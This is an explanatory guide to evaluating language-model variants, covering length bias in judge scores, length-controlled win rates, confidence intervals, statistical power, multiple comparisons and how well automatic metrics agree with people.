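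Citing sources can also justify a longer answer when a reader needs to check a claim. Łajewska and Balog found that citing sources increased trust more than any other feature they tested, though only for factual or technical questions. But a citation is useful only if it supports the claim, and readers may trust it without checking.

A longer answer can be less reliable as a whole even if its individual claims are just as accurate, because each added claim could be wrong. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 10% in an answer with five claims and 33% in an answer with 20. A judge that misses small errors will see the extra information without accounting for this added risk.

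Even accurate detail takes time to read. At 240 words a minute, Soumik's average short answer takes 16 seconds and the expanded version about 45. The extra half minute may not matter to someone studying a topic, but it delays someone who needs a quick answer, especially if the useful sentence comes last.

The same detail can be useful to one reader and padding to another. In the mountain example, a longer answer might add that water boils at about 90°C at 3,000 metres, so pasta takes longer to cook. That would help someone cooking in a mountain hut, but not someone who only wants to answer a quiz question.

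To find out what a variant's extra length consists of, a developer can take a random sample of prompts and mark each added sentence as necessary, useful, unnecessary or wrong. Whoever marks them should know what the user was trying to do, because they often can't tell from the text alone whether a detail was worth including.

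## Comparing answers as if they were equally long

Marking added sentences by hand is practical for a sample but not for a whole test set, so developers often adjust the score instead. This adjustment, called length control, estimates how two answers would compare if they were equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) introduced a form of it, which developers still use, for the AlpacaEval benchmark. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo.

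### Setting the length term to zero

The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For each prompt, the regression predicts how likely the tested model is to win:

P(win) = logistic(model term + length term + prompt term)

length term = length coefficient × tanh(d / s)

Here d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of d across prompts. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 50%. The tanh function makes each additional word count for less. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 76% of the largest possible length effect, and an answer two standard deviations longer gets 96%. The prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others.

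The calculation has three steps.

1. Estimate the difficulty of each prompt from the results of all the models on the leaderboard.
2. Estimate the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change the scores of earlier ones.
3. Set the length term to zero, keep everything else, and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts.

Suppose a variant has a model term of −0.2 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer than the original's. Without the prompt term, the two win rates are

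raw: logistic(−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76) = logistic(0.41) = 60%

controlled: logistic(−0.2) = 45%

The variant wins most comparisons, but the regression predicts that it would lose most of them at equal length. (A developer who compares only two models has to leave out the prompt term anyway, because one comparison per prompt can't show how hard the prompt is.)

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by telling models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows how much each model's win rate changed between the two instructions.

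| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

Length control worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by writing more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain from writing more grew slightly in points, though it shrank relative to the model's score. Some of the remaining gain may reflect a real difference in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

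Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this improvement could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, an open model with long answers, fell from 33.2% to 29.7%.

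### Matching the reference's length

Hu and colleagues avoid the regression by having the judge compare answers of similar length. For their benchmark AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to every AlpacaEval prompt, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares each answer with the reference from the same range, so a 150-word answer is never judged against a 350-word one.

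People and a GPT-4 judge each compared three styles of GPT-4 answer with the ordinary references and with the matched ones. The table shows the win rates in percent.

| Style of answer | People, ordinary reference | Judge, ordinary reference | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
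| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues criticize length control because its results are far from people's votes on the ordinary pairs, with a gap of 24 points for concise answers. That seems unfair, because those people compared answers of unequal length, while the controlled rate estimates the result at equal length. People's votes on the matched pairs are a better standard. The controlled rates differ from those votes by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The judge's rates with matched references are still closer, off by only about one point each, partly because the judge and the people saw the same pairs.

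AdapAlpaca can also show how much of a training gain comes from length. Tülu 2 70B, an open model, averaged 184 words per answer before a round of preference training and 267 afterwards. The training raised its win rate by 8.3 points against the ordinary references and by 7.0 against the length-matched ones, so most of the gain remained. But the longer answers were often compared with references from a different length range, so the comparison is fair only if GPT-4 writes equally good references at every length.

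### Calibrating individual scores

Length-controlled win rates need pairwise verdicts. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, adjust the scores of individual answers instead. They work mainly with reward models, which learn from human preferences to give each answer a score, usually as a signal for training other models. They treat a score as the answer's quality plus a bonus that depends only on its length, and they estimate the bonus from the scores of other answers of similar length:

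calibrated difference = (score of A − score of B) − (average score at A's length − average score at B's length)

Suppose answer A scores 7.0 and answer B scores 6.5, but answers as long as A average 6.2 and answers as long as B average 5.4. Based on length alone, A should lead by 0.8. It leads by only 0.5, so B is 0.3 ahead after adjusting for length.

Across 33 reward models, calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for subtracting a fixed amount per character. But Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer in RewardBench is usually the one labelled better, which makes it a favourable test. The comparison with Chatbot Arena is more convincing. When Huang and colleagues calibrated GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, the rank correlation with Arena's human votes rose from 0.927 to 0.974, almost the same as with length control (0.975).

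The method processes 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor, and a developer could apply it to a judge model's rubric scores. But it assumes that longer answers are no better on average. This is a problem if all the data come from a model that writes briefly and a wordier variant of it. The average score at each length then partly reflects which model wrote the answers, so calibration removes some of the real difference between the models.

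### Style control on public leaderboards

Researchers can also adjust people's votes for length. Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms to this regression for how the two answers differed in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and none of the formatting coefficients exceeded 0.031. With all four terms, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th place and GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th.

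The leaderboard, now called Arena, still uses this method and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled version as the default view of the text ranking from October 28, 2026. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to excluding style terms by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added two terms for biases unrelated to style, including a preference for the answer on the left in votes collected during direct chats.

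Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard. Answers 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Scale AI also controls for loading time, because users tended to prefer slower answers. Users may assume that a slower answer is more carefully thought out, but models that reason for longer may also write better answers, and controlling for loading time doesn't separate these two effects.

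### Objections to length control

Length control can remove credit for useful content along with bias. If a variant wins because it adds a warning that the original left out, its winning answers are also longer, so the regression attributes some of those wins to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, citing step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges' scores rose with length, but the relationship almost disappeared once the regression included people's scores for the same answers. The judges may therefore have been rewarding quality that people also recognized, unless people were also biased toward longer answers.

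The same doubt applies outside chat. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), AI-written peer reviews scored 0.65 points higher than human ones, but only 0.17 points higher after an adjustment for length. The longer reviews may have contained padding that impressed the judge or more analysis, and the adjustment gives the same result either way.

Defenders of length control can reply that a controlled rate isn't meant to measure everything a user gains from an answer. A second measure that does not reward length can also help. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) suppressed internal patterns linked to empathy in a Gemma model. A GPT-4o judge's score for one kind of empathy fell by 0.40, but after controlling for length and prompt the drop was only 0.13, too small to rule out chance. A separate classifier that did not reward length still showed a clear drop, so the change was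 probably real, although the judge's original score overstated it.

Another way to estimate the effect of length is to vary it deliberately. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has models answer the same cases at different levels of verbosity, then adjusts each score to a common reference length as a check on the main results. An answer with a safety-critical error still scores zero after this adjustment, however short it is. This design can't separate padding from useful detail, because an instruction to write more may produce both.

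The result also depends on the formula. AlpacaEval divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, while Chatbot Arena divides it by the combined length of the two answers. Under Chatbot Arena's formula, a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Both formulas apply one length effect to every kind of prompt, although judges are unlikely to favor length equally in an answer to a yes-or-no question and in an essay.

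Huang and colleagues use a more flexible method that fits a separate line around each length, and *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses smoothed averages within length ranges because the right formula is hard to know in advance. But no method can make up for missing data. If a variant's answers are at least 80 words longer than the original's on every prompt, there are no comparisons at equal length, and the controlled rate is an extrapolation. Plotting the win rate against the difference in length shows whether this is the case.

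A developer can also exploit the correction by cutting answers short. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the cut answers lost and the full ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. To limit this, Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large length coefficients, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. The penalty reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The same distortion can occur by accident if a variant often stops partway through difficult answers, so unfinished answers are worth counting before applying length control.

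Finally, a controlled win rate describes hypothetical answers. In the earlier example, users of the variant would get the long answers that won 60% of comparisons, not shorter ones. The controlled rate still helps explain why the variant won. To measure how the variant performs at the original's length, the developer can ask both models to answer in about 150 words, check that they kept to the limit, and have the judge compare the new answers.

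### Which figure to report

If two models write about the same amount on most prompts, the raw win rate is enough, because the length-controlled rate will usually be close to it. The raw rate should also come first when the question is which answers users prefer as delivered, especially if the votes come from people like the intended users. Their preference for longer answers is then part of the result, even though those answers may not help them more.

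The controlled rate is more informative when a developer wants to know whether training improved the content of the answers, or when a leaderboard compares models whose makers could raise their scores by writing more. It should appear with the uncontrolled rate so that readers can see how large the adjustment was. Recent work often gives both. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports them for AlpacaEval, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports them for Arena-Hard, using the same answers and verdicts for each rate.

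The developer should report average length beside every score, whichever win rate they use. Calculating it requires no regression or assumptions, although it doesn't show how much of a lead is due to length. For the example, a complete entry might be "raw win rate 60%, controlled win rate 45%, average length 240 words against 150". This shows readers that the variant's lead may depend on its longer answers, and could disappear if the developer later shortens them to save money.

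## Telling a small shift in score from noise

A variant of a model can outscore the original by luck, even if the developer has adjusted for length. Suppose both models answer 500 prompts, a judge scores the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the variant's average is 0.05 points higher. In a second test with new prompts and new answers, the variant might come out 0.10 points ahead or 0.03 behind. To interpret the first result, the developer needs to estimate how much the difference would vary from test to test.

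### Where the noise comes from

Chance affects the result through which prompts are in the test set, what each model writes, and what score the judge gives.

Judge noise is the easiest of these to observe, because the judge can compare the same answers again. Yorke (*Behind Aggregate Scores*, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same answers from two OpenAI models three times, on 500 Arena-Hard prompts at temperature 0. The overall score stayed between 52.8 and 54.0 out of 100, but the verdicts on 21.2% of prompts changed between win, tie and loss from one run to another. Of the 105 verdicts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. A developer can therefore trust the overall score much more than any single verdict.

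The choice of prompts often matters more than the judge's inconsistency. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ranked ten models on an earlier version of Arena-Hard and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every comparison ten times. In simulations, varying only the judge's run left 3 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the ranking too close to separate, while varying only the prompts left 6. Varying both also left 6, so a perfectly repeatable judge would have helped very little. Each model had one fixed answer per prompt, so the simulated effect of the prompts includes chance variation in what the models wrote.

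*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) separates variation in the models' answers from variation in the judges' grading. Three current models each produced three sets of answers, and the judges graded each set three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between sets of answers as between gradings of the same set. The published margin of error for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 1.11 percentage points, covers only new answers to the same 120 questions, and new questions would add more variation.

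Consistent errors, such as a judge's preference for one model's style, are a separate problem that more prompts can't remove.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

The developer should subtract the original's score from the variant's on each prompt and analyse these paired differences, rather than comparing two averages. Some prompts are harder than others for both models, and subtraction removes this shared difficulty. If the original scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four prompts and the variant scores 2, 2, 4 and 4, each model's scores vary more than the differences, which are 1, 0, 1 and 0.

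The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average difference and the true one, meaning the average over an unlimited supply of similar prompts:

standard error = s / √N

95% confidence interval = average difference ± 1.96 × standard error

Here, s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and N is the number of prompts. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true difference. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

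If s is 1.0, the standard error with 500 prompts is 0.045, and the interval for the 0.05-point lead runs from −0.04 to 0.14. The variant could be slightly worse than the original or clearly better. With one answer and one judge score per prompt, s already reflects all three kinds of noise, so the developer can calculate this interval without measuring them separately.

Pairing helps more when the two models' scores rise and fall together:

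s² = (SD of variant's scores)² + (SD of original's scores)² − 2 × correlation × (product of the two SDs)

If both standard deviations are 1.0 and the correlation is 0.5, s is 1.0. Ignoring the pairing is equivalent to setting the correlation to zero, which raises s to 1.41 and doubles the number of prompts needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar gain from pairing in 40 comparisons between open models, where the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

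The same method works for win rates, with each prompt counting as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie or 0 for a loss. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the margin of error is at most 3.5 points, so the 59.2% win rate that Zhang and colleagues reported is clearly above 50%, though the gain in quality may be small.

The multiplier 1.96 is suitable for roughly 100 prompts or more. For smaller tests, developers often use the bootstrap, which redraws prompts from the test set many times and measures how much the average changes. However, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow below 100 prompts. Arawjo's free package, evalstats, selects a more suitable method based on the type of score and the sample size. Kotawala found that a paired bootstrap worked well at 500 questions.

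### The smallest shift a test can detect

Before running a test, a developer can calculate its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test would usually find:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × s / √N

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. Adding 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of a significant result when the true difference is exactly that large. The table shows the results for an s of 1.0 on the 0-to-4 scale.

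| Prompts | Margin of error (95%) | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.280 |
| 200 | 0.139 | 0.198 |
| 500 | 0.088 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.089 |
| 3,140 | 0.035 | 0.050 |

Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many prompts. To find the number of prompts for a chosen difference, the developer can turn the formula around:

N = (2.80 × s / difference)²

For a difference of 0.05 this gives about 3,140 prompts.

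A test with only 500 prompts would detect a true shift of 0.05 about one time in five. Only a measured difference above 0.088 would count as significant, so every significant improvement would look at least 75% larger than it really was.

Kotawala gives a borderline example from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Two open models differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The usual significance test gave a *p*-value of 0.049, and an exact version gave 0.054, so the choice of method determined whether the difference was significant at the 0.05 level. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size would require about 20,000 questions.

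A difference measured on a small test set can also have the wrong sign. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compared ways of choosing which video frames to show a model. In 35.8% of random 200-question subsets of the full 900 questions, the effect had the opposite sign to the full-set result. The minimum detectable effect with 200 questions was 8.3 to 10.4 percentage points, but papers in that field often report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions.

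### What repeated answers can gain

A developer who can't find more prompts can have each model answer the same ones several times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, worked out how much this helps by splitting the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, into two parts. Prompt noise comes from differences between prompts in how much better one model tends to do. Generation noise comes from models writing different answers to the same prompt. With K answers per prompt from each model,

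variance of the average difference = (prompt variance + generation variance / K) / N

Averaging over answers reduces only the generation noise. Wang illustrates the reduction on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, for models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | Difference needed for significance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
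| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Combining pairing with averaging helps so much because they remove different sources of noise. Pairing removes the effect of task difficulty, which the compared scores share, and averaging removes random variation in the answers.

Wang found that, across many tests, generation noise was usually larger than prompt noise in paired comparisons. On 500 software tasks, one training run led another by 1.7 standard errors with a single answer per task, and by 3.5 after Wang averaged the results over five consecutive training checkpoints.

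Lowering the temperature can reduce generation noise without reducing the total noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from generation at temperature 0.8 and from the prompts at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), an earlier guide to these methods, also advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance.

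Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so generation noise may not dominate in rubric scores, where the judge adds noise of its own. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give a formula for an average score that includes the judge. Applied to paired differences, and leaving out consistent differences between judges, it becomes

variance = prompt variance / N + generation variance / (N × K) + judge variance / (N × K × J)

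where J is the number of times the judge scores each answer. Suppose the variances are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which again makes s equal to 1.0 with one answer and one score per prompt. A developer could then spend five times as many judge calls in three ways.

| Test | Judge calls per model | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, one answer each, scored once | 500 | 0.125 |
| 500 prompts, one answer each, scored five times | 2,500 | 0.115 |
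| 500 prompts, five answers each, scored once | 2,500 | 0.083 |
| 2,500 prompts, one answer each, scored once | 2,500 | 0.056 |

New prompts help most because they reduce all three kinds of noise. New answers reduce two, and repeated scoring reduces only one.

The size of each part varies between tests. On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found almost no generation noise for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so generating repeated answers from those models would have helped little. For the small judges that Yagubyan tested, 44.7% of the variation in single-answer scores was noise within the same question, which makes repeated scoring more worthwhile. A pilot with 50 prompts, three answers to each and two scores per answer would give a rough idea of which part is largest.

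None of these calculations accounts for randomness in training. Wang found that, on one test, models that differed only in their random training seed showed statistically significant differences more often than chance would produce. A developer who wants to recommend a training method, rather than one trained model, therefore has to train with it more than once.

### Prompts that belong together

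The standard error formula assumes that each prompt provides separate evidence. Five paraphrases of one question don't, because a variant that does well on the first will probably do well on the rest. The developer can correct for this by multiplying the required number of prompts by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation within groups

Suppose 500 prompts consist of 100 questions in five wordings each, and the paired differences for wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is then 3, so the test is as informative as one with about 167 independent prompts, and its minimum detectable effect rises from 0.125 to 0.217.

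Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group, so counting 500 prompts with five answers each as 2,500 independent results makes the standard error too small. According to *evalci* (2026), the correct standard error can be more than three times the one developers usually report. Averaging the five answers to each prompt before calculating the paired difference avoids the problem.

Kotawala applied the correction to the top ten models on an open leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. A gap between two models counted as resolved if the test had enough questions to detect a difference of that size 80% of the time. Treating all questions as independent left 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs unresolved, while grouping them by subject left 6 unresolved. The table shows four of the pairs.

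| Ranks compared | Gap (percentage points) | Questions needed, treated as separate | Questions needed, grouped by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 1,697 | 2,327 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 34,092 | 40,660 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 5,787 | 39,009 |

The largest gap in the table, between ranks 4 and 5, no longer looked secure once Kotawala grouped the questions by subject. Much of the gap came from particular subjects, so a test with other subjects might have given a very different result. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, it multiplied the number of questions needed by more than 31.

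The top two models, by contrast, are two releases from the same series. Their results on individual questions were correlated at 0.92, so a fairly small gap in score was enough to separate them. The results of a lightly changed variant and its original will often be similarly correlated, which makes small differences easier to detect.

Grouping by subject is right if the developer wants to use the 14 subjects to draw conclusions about a wider range that users might ask about. If users will only ever ask about these 14, in the same proportions, the correction is too strict. The result also depends on how the groups are chosen. Random groups left 4 pairs unresolved, as expected, while groups based on difficulty left all 9 unresolved.

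Power calculators, which estimate the required sample size, can introduce another error. If two models score 65% and 60% and their results have a correlation of 0.30, the test needs 1,028 questions. Kotawala lists three common formulas and tools that give 736 for an unpaired comparison. A user who multiplies this by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing gets 515, about half the required number. The result is too small because 736 reflects the variance of only one model's results, whereas the difference between two models contains noise from both. Another tool gives 1,471, which the same adjustment turns into 1,030. Calculating s from paired differences removes the need to know which convention a tool uses.

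### Several scores, several chances of a false alarm

Each additional score gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. With four independent scores, each tested at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19

A developer who tests ten variants on four scores makes 40 comparisons, and the probability rises to 87%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Each of four scores is then tested at the 1.25% level. With 500 prompts, this raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.125 to 0.149, and the developer would need 42% more prompts to bring it back to 0.125.

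Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by four, the next with 5% divided by three, and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Suppose the four *p*-values are 0.008, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. The first passes because it is below 0.0125. The second fails because it is above 0.0167, so only one difference counts as significant, compared with three without a correction.

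Helpfulness and correctness scores are usually correlated, so the chance of a false alarm across four qualities is probably below 19%. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid but are stricter than necessary. For tests with at least 30 prompts, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which takes the correlations into account. A developer can also choose in advance one score to base the decision on and use the others only for description.

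Comparisons that never appear in the final table also create extra chances of a false alarm. This happens when someone tries three judge prompts and reports the most favourable, or searches 14 subjects for one where the variant improved. Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they are significant has the same effect. Five evenly spaced checks raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. Some tests allow continuous checking, but Kotawala found that one required 2.15 times as many questions on MMLU-Pro.

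### When the test finds no difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally good. In the medical study, the gap in helpfulness was 0.10 points and the *p*-value was 0.76. If that came from an ordinary *t*-test, the standard error was about 0.3, and the study would usually have missed any difference smaller than about 0.9 points on its 1-to-5 scale. Fine-tuning could therefore have made the answers noticeably worse without the test detecting it.

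Bellibatlu and colleagues used three judges in an earlier version of their study and reported that rewording a prompt had no meaningful effect on factuality verdicts. They corrected this after testing 24 judges, when the effect was within the range they considered negligible for only four.

The confidence interval shows what a null result can rule out. If a variant averages 0.02 points lower than the original on 500 prompts, the interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.07, which is good evidence against a loss of 0.2 but not against one of 0.1. With 3,140 prompts and the same average, the interval would run from about −0.055 to 0.015. Lin used this approach to show that none of the frame-selection methods differed from evenly spaced frames by as much as 5 percentage points, though a gain of a few points remained possible. Anyone who wants to conclude that a variant is no worse has to decide beforehand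 how large a loss would be acceptable.

The average can also stay the same while scores on individual prompts change a lot, if half of the answers improve and half get worse. To check for this, the developer can compare two separate sets of answers from the original. If s is much larger between the variant and the original than between these two sets, the variant behaves differently.

### What to decide before looking at any score

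A threshold chosen after seeing the results can easily favour the conclusion the developer hoped for. Bellibatlu and colleagues disclose that they set their limit for a negligible effect after they had the first judge's results. The developer should write down the following plan before scoring the variant.

1. Name the score that will decide the comparison, and the smallest difference in it that would matter. List the other scores and the correction for multiple comparisons.
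2. Take s from an earlier comparison of similar models, or from a pilot on prompts that won't be in the main test. Calculate the required number of prompts, and increase it if the prompts come in groups.
3. Fix the prompts, the number of answers to each, the models' settings, and the judge's version and instructions. Decide how to treat missing or unreadable scores.
4. Score two separate sets of the original's answers as if one came from a variant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test like this, in which the true difference is known to be zero. A significant result will occur by chance about one time in 20, but if it recurs, the set-up or the standard error is probably wrong.
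5. Run the planned number of prompts without stopping early or adding more, unless the plan includes a test that allows it.
6. Report the average difference with its confidence interval, the number of prompts, s, and every comparison made. Publish the scores for each prompt if possible, so that others can repeat the calculation.

If the calculation in step 2 gives 3,140 prompts and only 500 are available, the developer knows before running the test that it can't reliably detect a difference of 0.05. The developer can then collect more prompts, average several answers per prompt, or accept that the test will detect only larger shifts.

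## Telling whether a real shift in score is a change in quality

With enough prompts, a developer can be almost certain that a variant scores 0.05 points higher than the original and still not know whether its answers are better. A confidence interval does not account for a metric that rewards something other than quality, or for a judge that has changed since it scored the original.

### How often people agree with a gap

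The best evidence on what a gap between two scores means comes from machine translation, where developers relied on BLEU for years while companies also paid people to rate the results. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) compared 3,344 pairs of translation systems. Bilingual raters scored translations from 0 to 100 without seeing a reference translation, and the researchers counted how often each metric gave the higher score to the same system as the raters did.

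| Metric | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, 1,717 pairs that people could tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% |
| BERTScore | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% |

COMET is a neural metric trained on human ratings of translations. The last column covers pairs whose human ratings differed significantly. On the other 1,627 pairs, BLEU matched the human ranking only about 60% of the time, but that ranking was partly due to chance.

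*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) used 6,530 pairs to estimate how large a gap in score has to be before people usually agree that the higher-scoring one is better. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 here, and COMET is the 2022 version.

| Agreement with people | Gap in BLEU | Gap in COMET |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.56 |
| 90% | Never reached | 0.94 |

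Adding more sentences to a test set lowers the *p*-value but leaves the gap between two systems' scores about the same. On a large enough test set, a gain of half a BLEU point will therefore be statistically significant, even though people would prefer the higher-scoring system only slightly more than half the time.

A gap in score also matched people's judgments more often when one system was an improved version of the other. In that case, people agreed with a gap of 2 BLEU points about 90% of the time, compared with about 55% when different teams had built the two systems. This is encouraging for a developer who compares a variant with its original, but the figures come from translation, and almost none of the systems were large language models. The 90% figure may also be too high for a variant fine-tuned on text like the references, as in the medical study.

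For summaries, the evidence on small gaps is weaker and less favourable. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found that papers typically reported improvements of about 0.5 ROUGE points on a 100-point scale. They used two collections of human ratings to check whether people agreed with gaps that small. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if ROUGE and people rank every pair of systems the same way, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree.

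| Collection | Systems | τ, all pairs | τ, pairs within 0.5 ROUGE points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 25 | 0.73 | 0.0 |

ROUGE looked useful over all pairs mainly because many of them were easy, with gaps of 5 to 10 points. On SummEval, only about 24 pairs were within half a point, and a τ of 0.08 means that ROUGE ranked roughly 13 of them the same way people did. Deutsch and colleagues warn that so few pairs can't support a firm conclusion, especially as the human rankings were also unstable. The results give no reason to trust a small ROUGE gain, though they don't prove that such gains are meaningless.

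### What newer evaluations of metrics add

In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 automatic translation metrics in 16 language pairs. Judges built on large language models were best at identifying the better translation system, but three older reference-based metrics ranked highest for scoring individual passages. These included BERTScore and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. The result surprised Lavie and colleagues, who say it needs further analysis. Until it is explained, it would be rash to discard overlap scores when looking for individual answers that went wrong.

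A judge's verdict is also less informative if developers trained the system to score well with that judge. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from the organizers of the same competition, raises this possibility and treats human evaluation as indispensable. The same caution applies to any variant whose training used the judge's scores.

References can also limit how well a metric measures quality. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that human references are no longer the best translations, and that metrics do not reflect this. If a variant's answer is better than the reference, making it more like the reference would raise its overlap score but lower its quality.

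### Severity and changes of judge

A judge model's scores depend on how severely it grades, though not on a reference's wording. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, the 12 judges graded the Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Despite this 219-point spread, the judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

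Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 100 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Human raters can also differ in severity, but training seems to reduce the difference. On four sets of English essays, two trained raters differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

If one judge scores both the original and the variant, its severity largely cancels out in the paired differences. It does not cancel out if the developer compares the variant's scores with last month's and the judge has changed since. Sunkavalli tested five version changes, and all five shifted the scores by more than chance could explain.

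| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

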